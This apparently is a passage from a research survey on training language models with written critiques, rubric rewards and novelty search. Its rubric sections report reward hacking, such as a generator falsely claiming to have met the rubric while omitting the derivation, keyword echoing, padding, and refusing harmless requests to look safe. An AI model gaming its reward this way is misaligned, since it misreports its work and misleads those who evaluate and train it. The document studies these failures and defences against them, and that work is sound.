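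This is the completeness axiom again, and sentiment is a poor way to satisfy it. The proof doesn't establish that ordering by sentiment matches the order of the true values. For example, "A lovely idea, but sadly it can't work" is warmer than "Dull, but it will work." Sentiment would also rank the tree-ring method against the new proof of an old theorem, even if neither is better.

If the assumption holds, the written critic ranks actions exactly as a scalar critic would. Its standard is also numerical, because it learns about success only from a final score of 0 or 1. Only the feedback it passes to the generator is non-numerical. PPO uses a number to determine how strongly training reinforces an action. In NLAC, the generator instead imitates a rewritten action, and the algorithm never has to convert a critique into a number or compare two critiques. But it also never checks whether the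 rewritten action is better, so if the critique is wrong, the generator keeps learning a bad repair until later outcomes correct the critic.

All the tasks in these experiments had such outcomes. The outcome of a research idea may come years later or never. Until then, the backup would train forecasts to agree with other forecasts, which can make them consistent without making them true. The experiments are good evidence that words can convey a fixed standard to a generator, but they don't test whether a critic can learn to write good critiques of open-ended ideas, which have no final score.

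### How much of a critique reaches the generator

Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of a written judgement they preserve. The table shows what each type of training might preserve of the written verdict on the tree-ring idea, including its warning about moving sodium.

| Type of training | What the generator learns from |
|---|---|
| Feedback-conditioned modelling | The original idea, the full comment and the improved idea |
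| Self-improvement | The improved idea, if the comment on it is favourable enough to keep it |
| Process supervision | A score for each step of the argument, with a low one for the step about sodium |
| Preference shaping | A single number based on the improved idea's win over the original |

NLAC falls between the first two types, since the critique shapes the improved action but is never shown to the generator in training. Tayal and colleagues warn that models which learn from full critiques may come to follow them even when the critiques are wrong, so preserving more of the critique isn't always safer. They also note that no theory yet establishes when written feedback makes learning more efficient.

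### Training a critic to be useful

A correct critique can be useless if, for example, it says "There is an error in the algebra" to a generator that can't find the error. In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Singh and colleagues therefore train a critic on how well its feedback helps the generator. The generator makes a first attempt, the critic comments on it, and the generator tries again. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the second attempt is correct and 0 if it isn't.

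The best feedback depends on how the generator responds to it, and the generator is learning too. The method handles this as a *bilevel* problem, in which one optimisation contains another:

$$\max_{\phi}\ U(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta} L(\phi, \theta)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters and $\theta$ for the generator's, and both $U$ and $L$ are the expected reward for the second attempt. So the critic should give the feedback that works best once the generator has learned to use it. Retraining the generator from scratch after every change to the critic would take far too much computation, so the algorithm trains both together and penalizes the gap between the current generator and one that makes the best use of the feedback.

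On 500 competition problems in mathematics, with models of 1 billion parameters, accuracy on the second attempt was as follows.

| Critic | Generator | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 35.4% |
| Trained | Untrained | 38.0% |
| Fixed request to think carefully | Trained | 39.6% |
| Trained | Trained, without the penalty | 41.8% |
| Trained | Trained, with the penalty | 46.6% |

Training both parts works better than training either one alone. The penalty adds almost five points. Most of the benefit comes from the first critique. In a test with a different model, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 70.2% after one round of feedback and to 71.6% after a second, then levelled off.

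The critic outputs text but learns from a scalar reward. It could earn the full reward by solving the problem itself and giving the generator the answer, which would not teach the generator to find its own mistakes. To train such a critic on research ideas, someone would first have to decide what counts as a successful second attempt.

In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the critique a smaller role. They argue that feedback is not itself something to optimise, and they use it only when every attempt at a problem has failed. The model then tries again with the feedback, and learns only if an automatic check confirms that some of the new answers are correct. Averaged over eight tests in mathematics, science and general reasoning, the method scored 46.3%, against 39.6% for GRPO. Unlike NLAC, it can learn from a bad repair only if the repair happens to pass the check, but it also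 needs a check to work at all.

A critic trained for the job can also outperform a larger general-purpose model. In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that a small trained critic gave better feedback than GPT-4 in three interactive environments.

### Searching with written feedback

Written feedback can also guide a search without changing the model's parameters. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to improve the prompts in systems built from language models. It runs a prompt on a few examples and collects the scores along with any text the evaluation produces, such as compiler errors. A language model uses this record to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. The new prompt joins the pool of candidates only if it scores higher than the old one on those examples.

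GEPA uses verbal feedback to propose changes to prompts and numerical scores to decide which changes to keep. To choose a prompt to build on, it finds those that score highest on at least one example, removes any that another prompt dominates, and draws at random from the rest, favouring those that are best on many examples. A prompt that solves one unusual case can therefore survive long enough to contribute to a better one, even if its average score isn't the highest. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and needed as little as one thirty-fifth as many trial runs.

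*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) replaces the score with a comparison. An evaluator chooses between each new candidate and the best one so far, and explains its choice. The generator reads all the explanations to date before proposing the next candidate. Lee and colleagues liken the explanations to the gradient in ordinary optimisation because they suggest a direction in which to move, whereas a preference without an explanation can only confirm afterwards that a move was good.

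They tested this on the design of drug-like molecules for six proteins. A program scored each molecule on its predicted binding strength, with a penalty for being unlike a drug. The average score was 9.91 with full feedback, 8.17 when the generator received only which molecule was better, and 7.81 when it received explanations for other molecules. The content of the explanations therefore mattered, though almost half of the gap between full feedback and preferences alone came from a single protein.

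Besides reasons for a preference, the explanations also included chemical measurements, details of the predicted binding and comparisons with known active compounds. The experiment therefore confirms that more information helps, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from putting that information into words. A list of numbers might have conveyed some of it equally well.

Another of their tests comes closer to judging without a formula. Language models drew unicorns and other subjects, and a judge model compared the drawings according to one of several tastes, such as minimalism or stained glass. After five rounds of feedback, the drawings usually beat those by a generator given the judge's full criteria in advance. The judge's feedback on particular drawings evidently included useful advice that its general criteria didn't. But as in Co-Scientist's tournament, the same kind of judge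 guided the work and picked the winners.

Feedback Descent always works from a single best candidate, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that strictly following the feedback may be too limiting in creative fields. If a critic keeps suggesting repairs to the tree-ring method, the generator may produce an excellent version of it and never reach a different idea.

### Blind spots that critic and generator share

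Many of these systems use one language model as both generator and critic, which is cheap but makes some mistakes hard to catch. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models overlook errors simply because the errors appear in their own answers. He inserted the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either into the user's message or into the model's answer, and let the model continue. The *blind spot* is the relative loss of accuracy when the mistake is the model's own:

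$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model's self-correction blind spot is the percentage by which its correction rate drops when an error appears in its own answer instead of the user's message. If the rate drops from 80% to 20%, the blind spot is 75%. The average across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. These models often failed to correct mistakes they were able to correct, which Tsui traces to training data that contain few examples of self-correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

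Tests with inserted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes as coming from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models probably didn't know enough to recognise some of the rest. Changing the prompt can't supply missing knowledge, and Tayal and colleagues make the same point about self-critique in general. If a model in a day-dreaming loop proposes an idea from an old paper it has never come across, it will also judge the idea to be new when it acts as critic.

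Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't stop models from favoring their own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images in a fresh conversation, without knowing which model had written them. They were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how hard each error was to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) shows why the adjustment for difficulty matters. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own mathematics, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so those errors may simply have been harder to find.

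Using the same model to write answers and give feedback on them is less of a problem when the critic is trained with an outside check. Singh and colleagues found that one model of 1 billion parameters doing both jobs reached 46.8% accuracy, about the same as the 46.6% for two separate models of that size. The checked answers in training could teach the model which feedback worked, even when the mistake was its own.

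A different model can help where no such check exists. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The study is small, and some of its records are of uncertain origin. One review from each model also wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the improvement may have come from the other model being a better reviewer rather than from a second point of view.

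Feedback from outside the models, such as from running a program or searching the literature, can supply facts that neither the generator nor the critic has. Tayal and colleagues caution that a model may still misidentify the cause of a failure even when a tool reports the failure accurately. For example, if a search finds no earlier paper on salt in tree rings, the critic has to determine whether the idea is new or the search used the wrong words.

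## Rubrics: written criteria added up into a reward

A *rubric* is a compromise between a written critique and a single score. It lists written criteria, a judge model marks each as met or not, and a formula combines the marks into one number. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to questions in medicine and science whose answers no program can check.

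### From criteria to a reward

In their method, a strong language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. It also labels each criterion by importance. Gunjal and colleagues turned the labels into weights: 1 for an essential point, 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall, 0.7 for an important point and 0.3 for an optional one. The judge model then gives each criterion $j$ a verdict $c_j$ of 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted average

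$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Training with GRPO then favours answers whose reward is above average for their question.

Suppose the question is how tree rings could reveal a town's past use of road salt, and two answers have different faults.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that roadside trees take up sodium from the salt | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that sodium can move between rings | 1 | No | Yes |
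| Proposes a test on a street whose salting records survive | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| States how many trees to sample | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Answer A could lead someone to assign the salt to the wrong winter. Answer B is sound but lacks detail. Their four verdicts differ but average to the same score, so training reinforces both answers equally. Different weights would break this tie. But an answer could still make up for omitting the warning by meeting enough minor criteria, unless the warning outweighs all of them combined.

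### When the verifier misreads the criteria

A rubric reward can also rise without the answers improving. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes. The *verifier*, the judge model that applies the rubric during training, may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric omits something that matters.

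To study verifier errors, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but took no part in the training. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of verdicts in medicine and 76% in science. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

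Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues computed an *exploitation rate*:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test questions. $N_k$ is 1 if the verifier credits criterion $k$ now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. For example, if the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

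Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When trained on medicine with the weak verifier, generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise as the smaller generator.

Because the rate is a share, it can rise even if false credits don't become more common. Once a generator stops improving, it earns few genuine new credits to balance the verifier's mistakes. The panel also makes mistakes. Its members scored 79 to 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement with human experts, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But results on HealthBench, an outside test that uses medical conversations and criteria written by physicians, suggest that the answers did get worse.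 The generator trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three types:

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36%). A criterion asks for at least three items, each with an explanation, and the verifier accepts several items without checking the explanations.
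- *Implied content that counts as stated* (35%). A criterion asks for a recommendation and the reason for it, and the verifier accepts the recommendation alone.
- *Imprecise matching* (29%). The verifier accepts a related idea in place of the one the criterion names. In the tree-ring example, it might accept "salt damages trees" as an explanation that trees take up sodium.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A better verifier therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

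Three frontier judges are expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no judge. They show the generator the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The *self-internalisation gap* is the average difference per token:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

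The gap is normally negative. It moves towards 0 as what the generator writes without seeing the rubric becomes more like what it would write with the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and was nearest to 0 within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The verifier's own reward peaked only at or near the end of training, so it did not indicate that training should stop.

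In the same test, the untrained generator scored 0.75 with the panel in medicine when it was given the rubric. Its score without the rubric never rose above 0.38 during training under the weak verifier. Much of what the generator had to learn was apparently which points the rubric covered.

### The letter of a criterion

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses the term *linguistic reward hacking* for answers that satisfy the literal wording of a criterion but violate its intended meaning. It describes three forms: padding an answer to make it look complete, sacrificing one criterion for another (such as refusing harmless requests to appear safe), and repeating the rubric's key words without doing the work. Shan and Shao present the concept as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding. Sacrificing one criterion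 for another seems to depend more on how the criteria are weighted than on how they are worded.

There is good evidence that generators can score well by repeating a rubric's key words. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that had to derive a formula in statistical physics. It wrote that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric's criteria, but it left out the derivation. The verifier gave it a perfect score. Another generator's answer to the same question contained formulas and scored 0.648. In a separate run, an answer about solid-state drives contained the instruction "provide a quantitative example" instead of an example, and earned 30 points out of 30.

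The generator that claimed to have met the rubric had first learned to imitate answers from a teacher model instructed to maximise the rubric score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for such claims. Wang and colleagues had the same verifier regrade the flagged answers, this time telling it to ignore mere claims and quote supporting text. The average score for all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

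A generator prepared differently, by learning to match a teacher's word-by-word predictions while writing its own answers, rarely made these claims. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889.

The regrading shows that the verifier could detect most of the empty claims once it had to look for evidence. The original instructions had asked only for "true" or "false" on each criterion, with no explanation. Shan and Shao distinguish linguistic from numerical reward hacking, but here the two combined. Loose wording and careless grading produced false credits, and the numerical reward trained the generator to earn more of them.

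### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect verifier can check only the criteria in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel judges compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

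Judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had grown to nearly three times their original length. Mahmoud and colleagues point to an imbalance in the rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could go wrong.

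The judges without the rubric still had general instructions to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. These instructions favoured the original model, but they don't explain the fall in factual correctness as easily. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the criteria's weight is for the absence of faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the other questions. This fits the proposed explanation, though the evidence is correlational.

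One remedy is to look for omissions before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric that asks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, searches for such answers in up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious flaw.
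2. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the flaw.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The method keeps the revision if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds that the valid criteria are intact.

On nine sets of paired answers, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher reward 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Generators trained with RubricArmor's rubrics also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The 77.1% average fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing actual answers. The method can repair only flaws that its quality judge recognises.

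Rubrics can also change during training. *CARE* (2026) treats an answer as a sign of hacking if it is much worse than a comparison answer with a similar score. It then rewrites the criterion that the generator exploited, or adds one if the rubric had none for the new fault. Shan and Shao describe another system in which "Ensure mathematical accuracy" became a criterion that named the correct answer, 144. Such a rubric is no longer a fixed objective, since the generator's answers help to change it. Shan and Shao warn that when a rubric and a generator adapt to each other, the criteria can drift from their original purpose.

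### Dropping criteria at random

At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes some of a question's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and computes the reward from the rest, which it leaves unchanged. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

They first trained without dropout and, every 20 steps, had the training verifier (again GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a difficult part of HealthBench. For an 8-billion-parameter generator, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's score kept rising to 72%. A judge that was too harsh by a constant amount would not produce a decline, so the decline suggests that the answers got worse. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its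 peak.

Dropout mainly affects answers that owe their advantage to a single criterion. Let $u$ be an answer's weighted lead over the average of its group, and $\delta_k$ its lead on criterion $k$ alone. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\,u_{\text{full}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $u_{\text{full}}$ is the lead under the complete rubric. Suppose one answer leads by 0.5 on a single criterion of weight 4, and another leads by 0.5 on each of four criteria of weight 1. Both have a full lead of 2. With $f$ at 0.5, both have an expected lead of 1, but the first answer's lead is either 2 or 0, while the second's usually stays close to 1. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward. The researchers offer this as an intuition and not as a proven explanation.

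Between steps 400 and 600, dropout raised the average score from the stronger judge by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit came mostly from a slower decline. In science, with 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter generator still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping training at the right time might achieve much of the same benefit, and the self-internalisation gap is one possible way to decide when to stop.

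Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can still reward a trick when the other is dropped. If a rubric states the same requirement twice, independent dropout at 50% removes both copies only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to half, and it improved the results further for every size of generator. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers led to a lower score than ordinary training.

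### Adding up verdicts or judging the whole

None of these remedies changes the weighted average. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the average is part of the problem, using two scores for medical answers. *Coverage* measures how well an answer meets detailed criteria like those in training. *Appropriateness* depends on criteria that physicians agreed on and training never used, such as whether the answer clearly states an urgent referral.

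Before any training, the researchers edited existing answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A generator can therefore raise its reward by dropping the advice and adding a medical term. After training, a model replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

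The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria and changed other parts of the training.

| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted average | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted average, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads all the criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

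Shorter answers barely helped, but both alternatives to the weighted average recovered about a third or more of the lost appropriateness. In the tree-ring example, grouping could pair the explanation about sodium with the warning, and the test with the number of trees. Answer A's reward would then fall to 0.33, while answer B's would stay at 0.67.

The weighted average therefore explains only part of the loss of appropriateness. No version regained the untrained model's level, and in science, regrouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered little of the loss. In writing, ordinary rubric training improved appropriateness, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Replacing each yes or no with the verifier's probability of a yes may not help much either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident verdicts have probabilities so close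 to 0 or 1 that the result is almost the same.

Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results with a judge that read the whole rubric and returned one score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, this method achieved a relative gain of up to 31% over a judge without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini supplied both the rewards and the HealthBench scores, so part of this gain may be false credit of the kind Mahmoud and colleagues found. The method's gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is smaller but more trustworthy, because those questions have definite answers.

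Both sets of experiments suggest that rubrics help more by putting the criteria in writing than by adding up the verdicts. Written criteria helped judges of every size tell better answers from worse ones, and helped small judges most. Separate verdicts also help researchers find faults, because they can be used to compute an exploitation rate or repair a faulty criterion, while a single overall score can't. A weighted average can be the right choice when breadth is the goal. It did slightly better than a method based on grouping on research questions where a good answer covers many points.

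Rubrics are also harder to write for a new research idea, because there is no reference answer to base them on. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, models scored 35.9% on HealthBench after training with rubrics based on reference answers, 32.0% with rubrics written without them, and 23.9% with a plain score from 1 to 10 instead of a rubric. So even a rubric written without a reference answer was much better than none. But a rubric's author can largely foresee the good answers to a medical question, which is harder to do for a new research idea.

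## Searching for novelty instead of an objective

When nobody can foresee a good result, a critic can reward candidates for differing from earlier ones instead of for making progress towards a goal. The best-known method of this kind, *novelty search*, comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly copies some candidates with random changes and discards the rest. Its inventors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, tested it on problems that did have a goal and found that it could reach goals that a search aimed directly at them kept missing.

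### When progress leads to a dead end

*Deception* occurs when a score for closeness to the goal steers a search away from the route that leads there. The intermediate results along that route, the *stepping stones*, may score badly, so the search discards them. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates deception with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To get out, they have to push their fingers together, which at first seems to make things worse.

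Their main test was a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicate the direction of the goal. The usual score in evolutionary computation, called *fitness*, is higher the closer the robot is to the goal when time runs out. But the maze has dead ends separated from the goal only by a wall. A robot stuck in one scores well, while a robot on the real route scores worse until it has gone most of the way. A search that copies the fittest robots therefore fills up with robots that drive into dead ends.

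### The novelty search algorithm

Novelty search keeps the rest of the evolutionary method and replaces only the score:

1. Let each network in the current population steer a robot.
2. Record the robot's *behaviour*, a short description of what it did. In the maze, this is just the position where it ended up.
3. Score the behaviour by its distance from the most similar behaviours so far.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the behaviour to a permanent archive.
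5. Copy the highest-scoring networks with random changes, and repeat.

The program also checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop. The score in step 3 is the *sparseness* of the region around a behaviour $x$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest behaviours in the archive and the current population. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the squared straight-line distance between end positions.

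Suppose $k$ is 2, the archive contains the end positions (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (6, 0), and the goal is at (1, 3), behind a wall. If we ignore the rest of the population, three new robots would score as follows.

| End position | Squared distances to the two nearest | Sparseness | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), in a dead end | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| (6, 2) | 4 and 29 | 16.5 | 5.1 |
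| (4, 5) | 29 and 32 | 30.5 | 3.6 |

A search for fitness would favour the robot in the dead end, which novelty search ranks last. If the other two robots enter the archive, a later robot that ends at (4, 4) gets a novelty score of 4.5, down from the 22.5 it would have scored without them.

The search is more than random wandering because the archive discourages it from returning to behaviours it has already found. Lehman and Stanley also used an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Once the robots have crashed into all the nearby walls, the only way to end somewhere new is to steer around them.

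In the easier of two mazes, novelty search and fitness search both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and fitness search needed 56,334. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, fitness search in 3, and random selection in 4, so selecting robots by their distance to the goal worked no better there than selecting them at random.

The method also helped a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk. At first every robot falls over, so a score for distance favours whichever robot falls furthest, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling until the easy ones run out and a robot has to stay upright to do anything new. It compared the robots' behaviour by their positions at each second of a 15-second trial. Over 50 runs, the best robot from each run walked an average of 4.04 metres with novelty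 search and 2.88 metres with the search for distance. The best robot from any run walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the search for distance.

### Pictures nobody had aimed for

Picbreeder was a website where people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by computing the brightness of every point from its coordinates. The site showed a user 15 pictures and made altered copies of the networks behind the user's favourites. Users could publish their results for others to continue evolving. One lineage led to a convincing skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them weren't trying to make a skull.

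Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether Picbreeder's software could find its users' pictures again when those pictures were the goal. They took six pictures from the site and replaced the users' choices with a formula that scored each candidate by its similarity to the target. They ran the search 20 times per target, with ten times Picbreeder's population and up to 30,000 generations per run.

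| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations, if successful | Generations on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks. The new crescents needed 26 connections on average, compared with 7 in the original.

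A better measure of similarity probably wouldn't have helped. Woolley and Stanley point out that the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure would have scored them even lower. The formula did work when there was less to search for. When they supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and left only the strengths of five connections to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

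The comparison is uneven, though, because Picbreeder's users never had to find the skull in particular. Any appealing picture would do, and Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as a target because somebody had already found it. They acknowledge that even a person trying to evolve it again from scratch would find it virtually impossible. They argue that Picbreeder should get credit for regularly producing good pictures of some kind, including cars, dolphins and butterflies. The same standard applies to a day-dreaming loop, which needs good ideas but no particular one. However, the critic on Picbreeder was human taste, so its success is weak evidence of how well an automatic measure of novelty would do.

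Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, reproduced the Picbreeder skull exactly by using it as a fixed target for gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which adjusts all the connections together to reduce the error. But the trained network was disorganised inside. It split single concepts into separate pieces and tied unrelated features together, while the Picbreeder network mostly avoided both problems. When the researchers varied individual connections, the Picbreeder network was much better at producing meaningful variations of the picture. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large AI models may be disorganised in the same way and that this could limit their creativity. This is a hypothesis, since their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture.

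### What novelty search depends on

Novelty search requires someone to decide what counts as a behaviour. End positions worked well in the maze partly because the goal was a position, so a search that kept reaching new positions was bound to find it. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots at the same distance on opposite sides of the goal counted as the same, so the search missed stepping stones to it.

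Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, say that a designer must know which features of a behaviour affect success, though not how they affect it. They also conclude that two candidates should count as the same when their descendants have equal chances of reaching each level of fitness. The search explores the same prospects twice if the novelty measure separates two such candidates, and it may drop the better candidate if the measure merges two with very different prospects. Designers can't apply this criterion directly, because anyone who could calculate those chances would already know which candidates were best.

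A measure of an idea's novelty based on wording would reward paraphrases, while one based on topic might not distinguish the original tree-ring method from a version that avoids the problem of moving sodium.

Novelty search can also fail when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and the search for fitness in 2. Describing behaviour in detail wasn't enough to cause this problem, since novelty search still worked in the closed maze when the description listed 200 positions along the robot's path, or 400 numbers. In the open maze, robots could score well by driving off in slightly different directions, which taught them nothing about avoiding walls. Similarly, a generator of ideas can change the town, the tree or the chemical in the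 tree-ring method and have a "new" idea each time.

Even in a closed maze, novelty search would continue after reaching the goal, producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley concede that such results don't interest people, and that novelty search doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one. Its score also doesn't distinguish a useful surprise from a useless or dangerous one. Two standard methods account for usefulness without returning to a single goal.

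### A minimum standard

Lehman and Stanley developed the simpler answer in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). They observed that all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, but meet them in very different ways. *Minimal criteria novelty search* works like this:

1. Generate candidates and record their behaviour, as before.
2. Check each one against a minimum standard of performance.
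3. Give a novelty score of zero to any that fail.
4. Score the others by sparseness and copy the most novel.

In the open maze, for example, the minimal criterion could be that a robot has to finish inside the walls. A robot that drove off into the distance would then get no credit, however new its direction. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that minimal criteria can speed up novelty search by shrinking the space of behaviours it has to explore.

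The standard has to suit early candidates as well as late ones. If all the early candidates fail, they all score zero, and the search has no guidance until one passes by luck. A strict standard can also bring deception back by rejecting candidates that would have led to better ones. For ideas, "has a testable consequence" might be a reasonable minimum.

*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) dropped the measure of novelty altogether. It evolved mazes alongside the robots that had to solve them, with each population providing the test for the other. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful paths through them. Brant and Stanley did not have to define a distance between behaviours, but they still had to choose a world in which the test was easy to apply.

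### The best of every kind

A minimum standard doesn't reward improvement beyond the minimum. *Quality-diversity* algorithms do, but they compare each candidate only with others of its own kind. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, describe the aim as finding the best possible example in every region of the space of behaviours, including regions where even the best is mediocre. For example, a search for the fastest organism would discard every bacterium, so finding the fastest bacterium requires comparing bacteria only with each other.

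The best-known of these algorithms is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

1. Choose a measure of quality and a few features in which candidates should vary.
2. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
3. Generate some random candidates and put each one in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
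4. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
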